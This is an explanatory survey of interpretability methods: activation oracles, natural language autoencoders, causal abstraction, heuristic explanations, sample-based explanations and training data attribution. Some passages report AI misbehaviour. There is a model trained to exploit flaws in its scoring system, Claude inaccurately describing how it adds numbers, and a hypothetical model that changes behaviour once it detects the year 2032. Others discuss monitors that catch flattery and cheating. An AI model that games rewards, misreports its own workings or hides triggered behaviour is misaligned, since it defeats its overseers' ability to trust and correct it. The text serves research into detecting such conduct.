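Verbalizers would be more useful if they indicated which answers to trust. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to get a confidence score from four oracles playing Taboo.

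Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer about the hidden word "blue". When Torrielli and colleagues instead asked the same question 20 times and counted how often the most common answer came up, the correct answer got 75% and the incorrect one 10%. This was the best-calibrated method for free-text answers. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better and more than doubled accuracy in the best case.

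*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also found that accepting an answer only when ten samples agreed made the accepted answers more precise but left more questions unanswered. This check can't catch mistakes that the oracle makes consistently. For example, if an oracle always guessed a person's country from their name, its samples would agree even when the guess was wrong.

### Training for fewer false claims

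Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy, judged by a language model that checked each description against the text and several possible continuations. When they used the reward throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vaguer. For example, a description that had named a particular Korean club and university became "likely university setting involving students or program involvement". Adding the reward only for the last 50 of 550 training steps made the claims substantially more accurate without making them vaguer. But the judge was told not to reward or penalize claims about the inner state of the model being described, so the training mostly removed errors that a careful reader could have caught.

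Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. An ordinary reconstructor produces a single estimate, so a description helps only if it changes the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. "Left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but the average is still zero, so this true description gets no reward. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy points up and to the right, "left or right" helps identify the direction as right.

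| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions. Flow-NLA still doesn't check whether the claims in its descriptions are true, and most of them lack support.

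In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and another to answer questions using only the reconstruction, which people can inspect. The method beat the best competing verbalizer by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist of a text and 9.3 on details, and it fabricated patients' names far less often in clinical summaries. However, many of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. The method is designed to recover the input text, so it does not address the question of privileged information.

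### Relying on descriptions for monitoring

Someone monitoring a model has to distinguish true accounts of it from equally plausible false ones. Denamganaï tested whether an NLA's descriptions help with this, using about 95 conversations for each of two models. A language model acting as the monitor used the NLA's description to try to pick the true account of each conversation from nine candidates. The other eight were copies with one or two details changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The score, called the gain, is 0% if the description helps no more than a description from another conversation, and 100% if the monitor always ranks the true account first.

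The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It was 92% to 100% with the transcript instead of the description, and 19% with an activation oracle instead of the NLA. For Qwen, monitors were much better at telling which conversation a description came from, with gains of 58% to 74%. This fits the title of an October critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). In practice, a monitor would check such details in the transcript, but the result is a bad sign for claims that can't be checked there.

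Oracles do better with narrower questions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) scored them as monitors on five tests, including detecting flattery of users and cheating on tasks. The average score was 0.849, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every bad case ranks above every harmless one. Different training data improved the detection of cheating but lowered the average to 0.817. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how training can also cause an oracle to miss particular concepts.

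Determining whether a hint caused a model's answer is harder, because the transcript isn't enough to tell. Bazzani and Mossing found that neither their improvements nor training beyond the first 100 steps made NLAs better at this. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. *Would this change your answer?* also found that NLAs gave no advantage over the transcript in predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

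Denamganaï's results suggest instead that the verbalizers failed to describe information that was in the activations, at least in his two models. In both, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, could detect whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of what the probe found.

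## Testing an informal explanation by experiment

A description such as "this unit detects dates" is informal, since nobody has fixed what counts as a date or as detecting one, but researchers can still draw predictions from it. If it is right, the unit should be active on texts with dates and inactive on other texts, and changing its activation should affect the network much as adding or removing a date would. (A unit can be a neuron, a sparse autoencoder feature or any other direction in a layer's activations.)

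Suppose an office checks forms with a tiny invented network. Its inputs are m, which is 1 if the text contains a word spelled like a month, y, which is 1 if it contains a four-digit number, and g, which is 1 if someone has signed the form. The network computes

u = ReLU(m + y − 1)

and accepts the form if u + g ≥ 2. Most people who saw the texts that activate u would say that it detects dates. They would be nearly right, but u is also active on "May I borrow 1500 pounds?" and inactive on "4/5/61".

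### Predicting when a unit is active

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring. A language model first writes a description of a neuron. A second model, the simulator, receives only the description and some texts, and predicts how active the neuron will be, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and around 0 if they are unrelated. *NeuronScope* (2026) specifies using texts that the describing model wasn't given.

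| Text | Prediction from "detects dates" | Actual u |
|---|---|---|
| born in May 1961 | 10 | 1 |
| due 3 June 2024 | 10 | 1 |
| no deadline | 0 | 0 |
| room 1204 | 0 | 0 |
| 4/5/61 | 10 | 0 |
| May I borrow 1500 pounds? | 0 | 1 |

The description scores a perfect 1 on the top four texts but only 0.33 on all six, where "a month word together with a four-digit number" still scores 1. The score depends heavily on whether the test includes difficult cases. OpenAI found that scores rose when it asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

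OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but most neurons were hard to describe. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. Bills and colleagues then looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, alternating between describing a combination and adjusting it to fit the description. This raised the average to 0.718. These combinations fit their descriptions partly because the search selected them to do so, so the score is weaker evidence that the network uses them as units.

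The choice of score also affects which descriptions rate highest. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on pictures of pets. Recall is the share of the neuron's active cases that the description covers, and on this score "animal" does as well as "pet". Precision is the share of the cases covered by the description in which the neuron is active, and on this score "dog" and "cat" do as well as "pet". A third score divides the number of cases where the description applies and the neuron is active by the number where at least one of these is true. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. The research group EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased toward recall and therefore too generous to broad descriptions.

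*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, so scores from different projects are hard to compare. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) points out that the layout of the test data can reveal the right answers. In a small test, it found no sign that this changed which descriptions scored highest, but it warns against concluding that the problem is harmless.

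### Whether the network uses the unit

A simulation score covers only what activates a unit. If the form checker ignored u when deciding, the description of u would get the same score. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore scores what activates a unit separately from what the unit does to the output.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that a feature can respond strongly to a name yet have little effect on the model's output. GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right answer is "Ann". Munigety found sparse autoencoder features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one of them reduced the model's preference for that name, but with fifteen removed at once, the model still got 98% of the test sentences right. The features that responded most selectively to one name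 tended to have less effect on the output. When the sentences were reworded, the features still responded to their names, but their effects weakened considerably.

This was a small study, using a small model and 16 names. Other parts of the network may carry the same information as the features, so the remaining accuracy doesn't show that the features do nothing. But "detects the name Ann" could be an excellent description of when a feature is active and a poor explanation of why the model wrote "Ann".

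### Swapping activations

Researchers can also test a whole proposed algorithm. For the form checker, one candidate is "check whether there is a date, check whether there is a signature, and accept if there are both." An alignment pairs each intermediate step of the algorithm with a part of the network, here "there is a date" with u. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the result of a step always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose this as a definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Their definition allows some regrouping of the network's activations first.

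The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of patching. The experimenter runs the network on a base input but replaces one part's activation with its value on a source input, makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs.

| | Text | Signed | u | u + g | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | room 1204 | yes | 0 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
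| Source | born in May 1961 | no | 1 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| Base with the source's u | – | yes | 1 | 2 | accept | accept |

The network rejects both original forms, so the swap did more than copy the source's answer. It combined the date from one form with the signature from the other, as the algorithm predicts.

Other swaps show the flaw in the description. If the source is "May I borrow 1500 pounds?", the network accepts the signed base form but the algorithm refuses it, because the source contains no date. If the source is "4/5/61", the network refuses the form and the algorithm accepts it. The network and the algorithm agree for four of the six source texts. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy. They always agree on an unsigned base form, because both refuse it whatever the source is. Testing equal numbers of signed and unsigned forms would therefore raise the accuracy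 from 67% to 83% without improving the description.

Large models allow too many swaps to test them all, so the reported accuracy usually comes from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes statistical guarantees for such samples that hold no matter when the experimenter stops sampling. These guarantees account for sampling error but not for a badly chosen alignment.

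### Causal scrubbing

Chan and others introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test whether the differences between inputs that an explanation treats as irrelevant are in fact irrelevant. If u matters only because it detects dates, its activations on any two dated texts should be interchangeable, and so should its activations on any two undated texts. The experimenter randomly replaces activations throughout the network with supposedly interchangeable ones and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

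Suppose all six forms are signed, and u is 1, 1 and 0 for the dated texts and 0, 0 and 1 for the undated ones. After random replacement within each group, the network keeps its original decision only 56% of the time on average, so the description fails. If we instead group the texts by the correct description, a month word with a four-digit number, every decision stays the same.

Whether a description passes the test can depend on what the experimenter measures. Before scrubbing, the network correctly accepts or refuses four of the six forms. After scrubbing by "dates", its expected accuracy is still four out of six, because the new mistakes and new successes cancel out. An experimenter who compared only overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the description had passed.

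### Many algorithms can pass

More than one explanation may get a perfect score in a swap test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks to compute simple logical functions, so that they could list the possible explanations. One network computed the XOR of two inputs, which can be computed in several ways, for example as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a".

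They searched this network in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they found 85 that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly when run alone. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.
- Starting from algorithms, they tested two candidates. Both passed every swap, with a total of 159 different alignments.

Larger networks generally had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

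These totals overstate the disagreement about how the networks compute, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when both propose the same algorithm and only place it in different neurons. Still, two different algorithms passed the same test on the same network, so passing doesn't establish which one the network uses. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

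Nobody can repeat the count in large language models, because they are too big to search exhaustively. But in a larger digit classifier, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone, which suggests that the problem persists as networks grow.

### When the alignment does the work

In trained networks, a step of an algorithm rarely corresponds to a distinct group of neurons. Researchers therefore use a program to search for a transformation of a layer's activations that makes one or more of the new coordinates represent the step. The standard method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a rotation until swapping the values of those coordinates between inputs gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

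The test becomes meaningless if there are no limits on the transformation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that any algorithm for a task can then pass as a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that its activations can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. If the activations identify the input completely, a complicated transformation can act as a lookup table. For every swap, it can supply an activation that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts, so the transformation does the computing that the experimenter attributes to the network.

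Flexible alignments can reach high interchange accuracy even when the network can't do the task. On sentences like the one about Ann and Tom, they reached 100% with language models whose weights were still random.

One reply is to allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. This is partly justified because later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. In the same experiments, the accuracy of linear alignments roughly followed the model's progress in learning the task, although the alignments were sometimes more accurate than the model. But researchers have found that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear test could miss it.

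Linear alignments can mislead too. Suppose another form checker ignores dates. One internal value, d, is 2 for a dated form and −2 for an undated one, but no later part of the network uses it. A second value, a, is 1 for a signed form and −1 for an unsigned one, and the network accepts the form if a > 0.

| Unsigned form | d | a | d + a | d − a | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | refuse |
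| Dated | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | refuse |
| Undated, with the dated form's d + a | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | accept |

The swap changes the sum d + a but not the difference, which is equivalent to rotating the axes by 45 degrees and changing one coordinate. It makes it look as if a date gets the form accepted, though the network never uses the date. The explanation "detects dates" would also get a perfect simulation score for d + a on these forms.

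Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such a combination a parasite feature. It joins a direction that only distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. In the language model Pythia 1B, they made the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The model clearly doesn't use that algorithm, since it doesn't write "the woman are". The dated, unsigned form exposes the same kind of error, because the network rejects that form.

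A false explanation is harder to detect when the algorithm it describes is more plausible. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, the school method that Claude wrongly reported using. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so if Llama carries the one, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not make such swaps work reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates could.

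Several findings suggest that this was a parasite feature. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. By contrast, when the team aligned the model's real rule for singular and plural verbs, the two directions were not perpendicular. The team could also link the carry signal to changes other than 10, which makes no sense for a real carry. Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, but this result is not decisive because the rest of the network might have compensated.

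### Predicting new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted alignments and count every such alignment as an implementation, because each one gives real control over the network, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People want to know what a network will do in cases they haven't tried, so an explanation should predict those cases. If u detects dates, it should respond to "4/5/61" even if nobody used that format when choosing the description.

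The flexible alignments for untrained models failed this test. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. They had apparently memorised facts about particular names.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide positive evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, where they used a model's internal features to predict whether its answers would be correct. On unfamiliar kinds of input, features shown to play a causal role predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their effects. In one such case, which Geiger and colleagues describe, a model has to judge whether a price lies within a given range, and the currency changes to Turkish lira.

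Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise rate explanations by how well they predict data that was unavailable when the explanations were devised. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that small edits would make them more complicated or a worse fit to the data. The explanation "dates, and also requests to borrow money in May" is easy to vary because its author can add another exception after each failure.

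Testing predictions on new inputs is a good way to reject overfitted explanations, but it can't distinguish between algorithms that give the same output for every input, as the loan network and its rival rule do. This limitation matters to someone who wants to know how the network reached a decision, though Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

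### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, is developing an alternative to experiments and proofs called heuristic explanations. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are too strict for large networks, because a proof cannot discount structureless errors without showing that no further structure exists. A heuristic explanation instead assumes no further structure until someone points some out, and gives a best estimate on that basis.

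For example, suppose 20% of forms contain a month word, 30% a four-digit number and 50% a signature. These figures alone prove only that the original form checker accepts between 0% and 20% of forms. If the three facts are unrelated, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%. Then somebody points out that month words and four-digit numbers often occur together, because people write dates, and that 15% of forms contain both. The estimate rises to 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5%. It would change again if people signed dated forms more often than undated ones.

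ARC tried this approach on the models that find the largest of four numbers, and its estimates came much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven bounds did. To compare heuristic explanations, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, measured in bits: how many details of the explanation happen to hold, and how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation. ARC's example is a logic circuit that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its inputs. With no explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an "or" adds one bit of explanation but brings the total down to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other brings the total down to 23 bits, all from the explanation itself, because a statement or its opposite is always true. This explanation is also a proof, which a heuristic explanation doesn't have to be.

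ARC now aims to produce estimates that are more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation. For example, if a ReLU's input follows the standard bell curve, a formula gives the ReLU's average output exactly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006. In deeper layers the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so ARC's method tracks the most important deviations from layer to layer.

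ARC reported its latest results in May 2026, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, its best methods estimated the average output more accurately than sampling did across a wide range of computing budgets. In some cases they matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run, because ARC had not optimised them for the hardware.

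The gains were even larger for rare events. A sample of N inputs is nearly useless for events much rarer than one in N. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than one in N.

All these networks had random weights, and the method relies on that. Training creates specific patterns that the method would have to track, and ARC hasn't yet worked out how to find them. So far, the results don't explain any decision by a trained network.

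Unlike a proven bound, a heuristic estimate can change when someone points out something new. ARC also hasn't settled how to define a good estimate. In *Research update*, it rejected one natural formal standard, which it calls accuracy, after running into obstacles even on simple problems.

This matters most for the failures that ARC hopes to catch. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on ordinary inputs would miss this behaviour. An estimate based on the model's weights could in principle include it, but only if the method identifies the unit that detects the date.

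## What the model's training data allows an explanation to show

Tests on ordinary inputs won't show how a model would behave in 2032, and they may not even show which of two everyday facts it relies on. Suppose the bank's past loan applicants with a steady income were exactly those who were existing customers. The bank's records then contain only applicants with x1 = x2, which are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The loan network refuses the first two and approves the other two. The rules "approve if steady income" and "approve if existing customer" make the same four decisions. The network and the two rules differ only on applicants with x1 ≠ x2, and the bank has never had any.

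| Applicant missing from the records | Network | Approve if income | Approve if customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | approve | refuse | approve |
| (0, 1, 1) | refuse | refuse | approve |
| (1, 0, 0) | approve | approve | refuse |
| (1, 0, 1) | approve | approve | refuse |

Each of the four missing rows could be an approval or a refusal, so 16 different sets of decisions fit the records equally well. More records of the same four kinds would not reduce that number.

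A proof over all eight inputs distinguishes the network, the income rule and the customer rule from one another. For the applicant (1, 1, 0), the abductive explanations of approval are {x1} and {x2, x3} for the network, only {x1} for the income rule, and only {x2} for the customer rule. But such a proof can't distinguish the network from its rival rule, because the two make the same decision on all eight inputs.

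A proof over realistic inputs covers only applicants with x1 = x2. Everyone in that group who has an account also has an income and gets the loan, so an account alone is now enough. This makes x3 unnecessary in the set {x2, x3}, and the network's abductive explanations become {x1} and {x2}. The income rule has the same two explanations, even though it ignores x2. When the proof is restricted to realistic applicants, it therefore no longer distinguishes the two models.

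Activations can still separate models that agree on every realistic applicant, as they do for the network and its rival rule.

Neither domain is right for every purpose. The unrestricted explanation {x2, x3} depends on the network approving (0, 1, 0), a combination that doesn't appear in the records. The network does approve this input, but only because of how training happened to set the weights, not because of anything the bank learned about borrowers. The restricted explanation {x2} leaves out applicants unlike those in the records, so it becomes false if an existing customer with a default and no steady income, (0, 1, 1), applies, because the network refuses that applicant.

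### Many models fit the same data

Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification. The founding work on the subject, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples kept back from training). Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlations, so models that do equally well on them can behave very differently in use. The study found examples in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of patients' risks from health records.

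Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of using a model in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Changed conditions expose underspecification, but it exists from the start because the training data don't determine which model to choose. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures it by the number of ways to fit the training data that give different predictions outside that data. The larger the number, the more the result depends on arbitrary factors such as the random numbers used to start training.

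Models trained on the same examples can differ greatly on some kinds of question. In a 2020 study, McCoy and others trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The main differences between the copies were the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But scores ranged from 0% to 66% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

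Underspecification limits what an explanation of a model can teach us about the world. Suppose two banks train networks on the same records, and by chance one learns the income rule and the other the customer rule. Each bank could publish a true, verified explanation of its own network, but anyone who read both as findings about who repays loans would get conflicting answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that training data inherit structure from the world, which is why a model can learn something general from them. But the structure in these records is that income and accounts go together. To find out which one matters for repayment, a bank would have to lend to some people who have only one of them.

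*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025) gives a small example with four yes-or-no features. A standard program used seven of the 16 possible inputs, with their correct classes, to produce a decision tree. The tree uses only the first feature, x1, so it is easy to prove that x1 = 1 guarantees the tree's answer. The proof is correct for the tree, but the tree misclassifies some of the 16 inputs, because x1 = 1 alone does not guarantee the correct class.

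### Explanations that respect constraints

Some correlations exist only because of which records were collected, while others hold by definition. An applicant can't be 25 years old and have 30 years of work experience, so a proof that covers such applicants includes impossible cases. The usual remedy is to require an explanation to be sufficient only for inputs that satisfy the known constraints.

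This can shorten explanations by removing counterexamples that could never occur. It also changes the contrastive explanations. Without the constraint x1 = x2, the applicant (1, 1, 0) could lose the loan by losing her income and defaulting. With the constraint, she can't lose her income and keep the account, so the only contrastive explanation left is {x1, x2}.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, argue that discarding impossible inputs is not enough, because some of the remaining explanations are true only because one fact implies another. One of their examples fits the loan setting. Suppose the bank uses the income rule, and everyone with a steady income has an account, but some account holders have no steady income. For a refused applicant with neither, "no steady income" guarantees refusal. "No account" also guarantees refusal, because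 nobody without an account has a steady income, even though the rule doesn't use account status.

There can be very many such superfluous explanations. Suppose a database marks a customer as a "good payer" if they paid at least five of their last ten bills on time, and a model approves a loan for anyone with that mark. If a customer paid all ten on time, any five of those payments guarantee the mark and therefore the loan. There are 252 ways to choose five payments out of ten, so this decision has 253 abductive explanations, and only one of them, the mark itself, is based on what the model uses.

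Cooper and Amgoud solve this by comparing the coverage of explanations, meaning the set of realistic inputs that each one applies to. They reject an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. "Good payer" covers every customer with at least five payments on time, while each set of five particular payments covers only some of them, so they reject all 252 sets. In the refused applicant example, "no income" covers account holders without an income as well as people with neither an account nor an income, so it replaces "no account".

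Coverage doesn't help choose between explanations when the correlation is perfect in both directions. If x1 = x2, "steady income" and "existing customer" cover exactly the same people. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition keeps one explanation from each group of equivalents, and it can be either of these two. A bank using this definition could therefore truthfully report "existing customer" as the explanation of a decision made by the income rule.

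The method also takes a lot of computation, because a verifier must show that no other explanation has wider coverage, and each rival explanation needs its own proof. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the problem therefore belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder than ordinary verification. The result also depends on someone supplying the right constraints. Cooper and Amgoud's example "pregnant patients are women" is a safer assumption than "customers have steady incomes", which could become false if the bank's next advertising campaign attracted different customers.

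### Explanations computed from samples

Checking sufficiency only on a sample, such as the training records, takes less computation, and nuSHAP also uses this approach. A set of features passes if all records with the same values for those features have the same decision. With 10,000 records and 300 features, this takes at most about three million comparisons. The method also doesn't require the model's weights, so it works on networks that are too large to verify or that their owners keep secret. Marques-Silva presents it as one way around the difficulty of explaining large networks, though "not without drawbacks".

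Cooper and Amgoud note that an explanation from a sample is mathematically an abductive explanation under the artificial constraint that only the inputs in the sample are possible. For the loan records, this again gives {x1} and {x2}. Unlike a real constraint, however, a sample doesn't rule out the applicants missing from it.

Because of that difference, explanations based on samples aren't guaranteed to be coherent. Coherence means that explanations of two different decisions never both apply to the same possible input. Explanations proved over the whole domain are always coherent, since the network can't both approve and refuse the same applicant. In the loan records, everyone with a steady income was approved and everyone without an account was refused, so "steady income" could explain one customer's approval and "no account" could explain another person's refusal. Both explanations apply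 to someone with an income and no account, (1, 0, 0). The network approves that applicant, so the explanation of the refusal is false as a general claim.

Cooper and Amgoud illustrate the problem with a program that sorts animals into mammals and others. If a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not one because it lays eggs, the two explanations contradict each other for the platypus, which does both, but nobody would notice this in a sample without a platypus.

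A cleverer algorithm can't restore the guarantee without giving up something else. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no method based on samples can always return an explanation, keep its explanations coherent and leave out every feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary. A sample of three applicants is enough to see why:

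- One has neither an income nor an account, and the bank refuses the loan.
- One has only an account, and the bank refers the case to a manager.
- One has only an income, and the bank approves the loan.

The only minimal explanation of the referral is having an account, and the only minimal explanation of the approval is having an income. Anyone with both fits both explanations. The method could avoid this conflict by adding "no income" to the first explanation or "no account" to the second, but nothing in the sample shows that either addition is needed.

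Amgoud and colleagues describe several ways to keep explanations coherent, but these make the explanations longer. One way is to train a simple surrogate model, such as a decision tree, on the sample and explain the surrogate instead of the original model. The surrogate's explanations can't contradict each other, because it gives one answer for each input, but the proof then applies only to the surrogate.

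They also show that an explanation that holds over all inputs will pass the test on any sample. False explanations can pass too, and they are often shorter. In the loan records, the true guarantee {x2, x3} passes, but a method that looks for minimal sets returns {x2} instead, which does not guarantee the network's decision. This is consistent with the experiments in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, where at most 25% of the explanations from two popular sampling methods, Anchors and SIS, were sufficient.

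Contrastive explanations don't have this weakness, because one example is enough to confirm that a change can alter the decision. At worst, the sample doesn't include a smaller change that would also have altered it.

Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, identify which guarantees follow from a sample alone. Their method starts from complete records and merges them. If (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) were both approved, then x3 makes no difference when the other two facts are 1, so "steady income and existing customer" guarantees approval. They prove that explanations derived this way are the only ones that hold for every model consistent with the sample. For the loan records, {x1, x2} is the shortest such explanation of the approval of (1, 1, 0). It holds for all 16 possible models, including the network, the income rule and the customer rule.

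The sample must contain every input the explanation covers. For the explanation to leave out 20 yes-or-no features, the sample would need all 1,048,576 combinations of their values, each with the same decision. A sample of images or text will almost never contain all the combinations needed, so the explanation would have to include nearly every feature.

### Tracing a decision to training examples

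Training data attribution explains a decision by naming the training examples behind it. For an applicant refused a loan, the explanation might be a list of past borrowers whose defaults led the model to refuse people like her. The explanation has an exact meaning if "behind" is defined by a test, which is to retrain the model without those examples and check whether the decision changes.

Retraining for every example would take far too long, so researchers estimate the result. The best-known estimate, the influence function, comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over n examples. Giving one training example z slightly more weight would shift that minimum a little. The effect on the loss L for a decision z′ is

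influence(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which lists how much the loss on z would change with each of the model's weights, and ∇L(z′) is the same for the decision. H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. If it curves sharply, a single example can't move the weights far. Removing z reduces its weight in the average loss by 1/n, so the predicted change in the loss on z′ is −1/n times the influence.

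A model with a single weight θ shows how the estimate compares with retraining. It predicts that every borrower has a chance θ of repaying, and its loss on an example is ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who didn't. Training it on ten borrowers, eight of whom repaid, gives θ = 0.8. For a borrower who didn't repay, the gradient is 0.8 and H is 1, so the estimate is that removing this borrower would raise θ by 0.8/10, to 0.88. Retraining on the other nine gives 8/9, or about 0.889.

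Large networks satisfy the assumptions much less well. Training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, and researchers have to approximate H because it has as many rows and columns as the network has weights. The confirming test is also harder to run, because retraining with a different random start can change a decision by itself, and removing one example among billions rarely has a visible effect. Researchers therefore remove many random groups of examples, retrain each time, and check whether the estimates predict the changes. In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom reported that existing methods' estimates for large models often correlated only weakly with the real effects. Their method, MAGIC, produced estimates much closer to the real effects by calculating how each example affects the whole course of training, not just its end point.

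Studies of the largest language models mostly estimate the influence of training texts without retraining the model. In 2023, Grosse and others at Anthropic approximated influence functions for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential texts tended to share words with the output for smaller models and its theme for larger ones. The influence almost vanished when two key phrases appeared in the opposite order. In 2024, Ruis and others compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems. The most influential documents for a factual question often contained the answer. For the mathematical problems they usually didn't, but many demonstrated a suitable method, for example in a formula or code. This suggests that the models had learned procedures and weren't just recalling answers. However, the influence is only estimated, and the documents could have been influential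 for some other reason.

Attribution also can't separate the effects of features that are correlated in the training data. If the loan network approves (1, 1, 0), the influential examples will probably be past customers who had an income and repaid. All of these customers also had accounts. Retraining without them might well reverse the decision, which would confirm that they mattered, but it would not show whether the network had learned from their incomes or their accounts.

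### How Anthropic traced language switching to faulty data

Sometimes a model's behaviour is so distinctive that people can find its source without a formula. In a February 2026 report on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described prompts that made an early version of the model mention instructions from Jones Foods, a company invented for a published AI safety experiment. Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4, and believes that model learned it from transcripts released with the experiment.

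Searching the training data also works well when the investigator knows where to look. The version of Claude trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system had learned about those flaws from documents about a fictional academic paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let some of their AI auditors search its training data. Auditors that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the documents, often found them almost immediately. Those that could also search the later training data did worse, because they expected the cause to be there and spent most of their searches on it.

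The language-switching case was harder because the researchers could not tell from the output where it came from. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. In one message, a distressed user said their mother was asleep in the next room and they were drinking vodka. The model answered in Russian. It still did so when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne, so the mention of vodka was not necessary for the switch.

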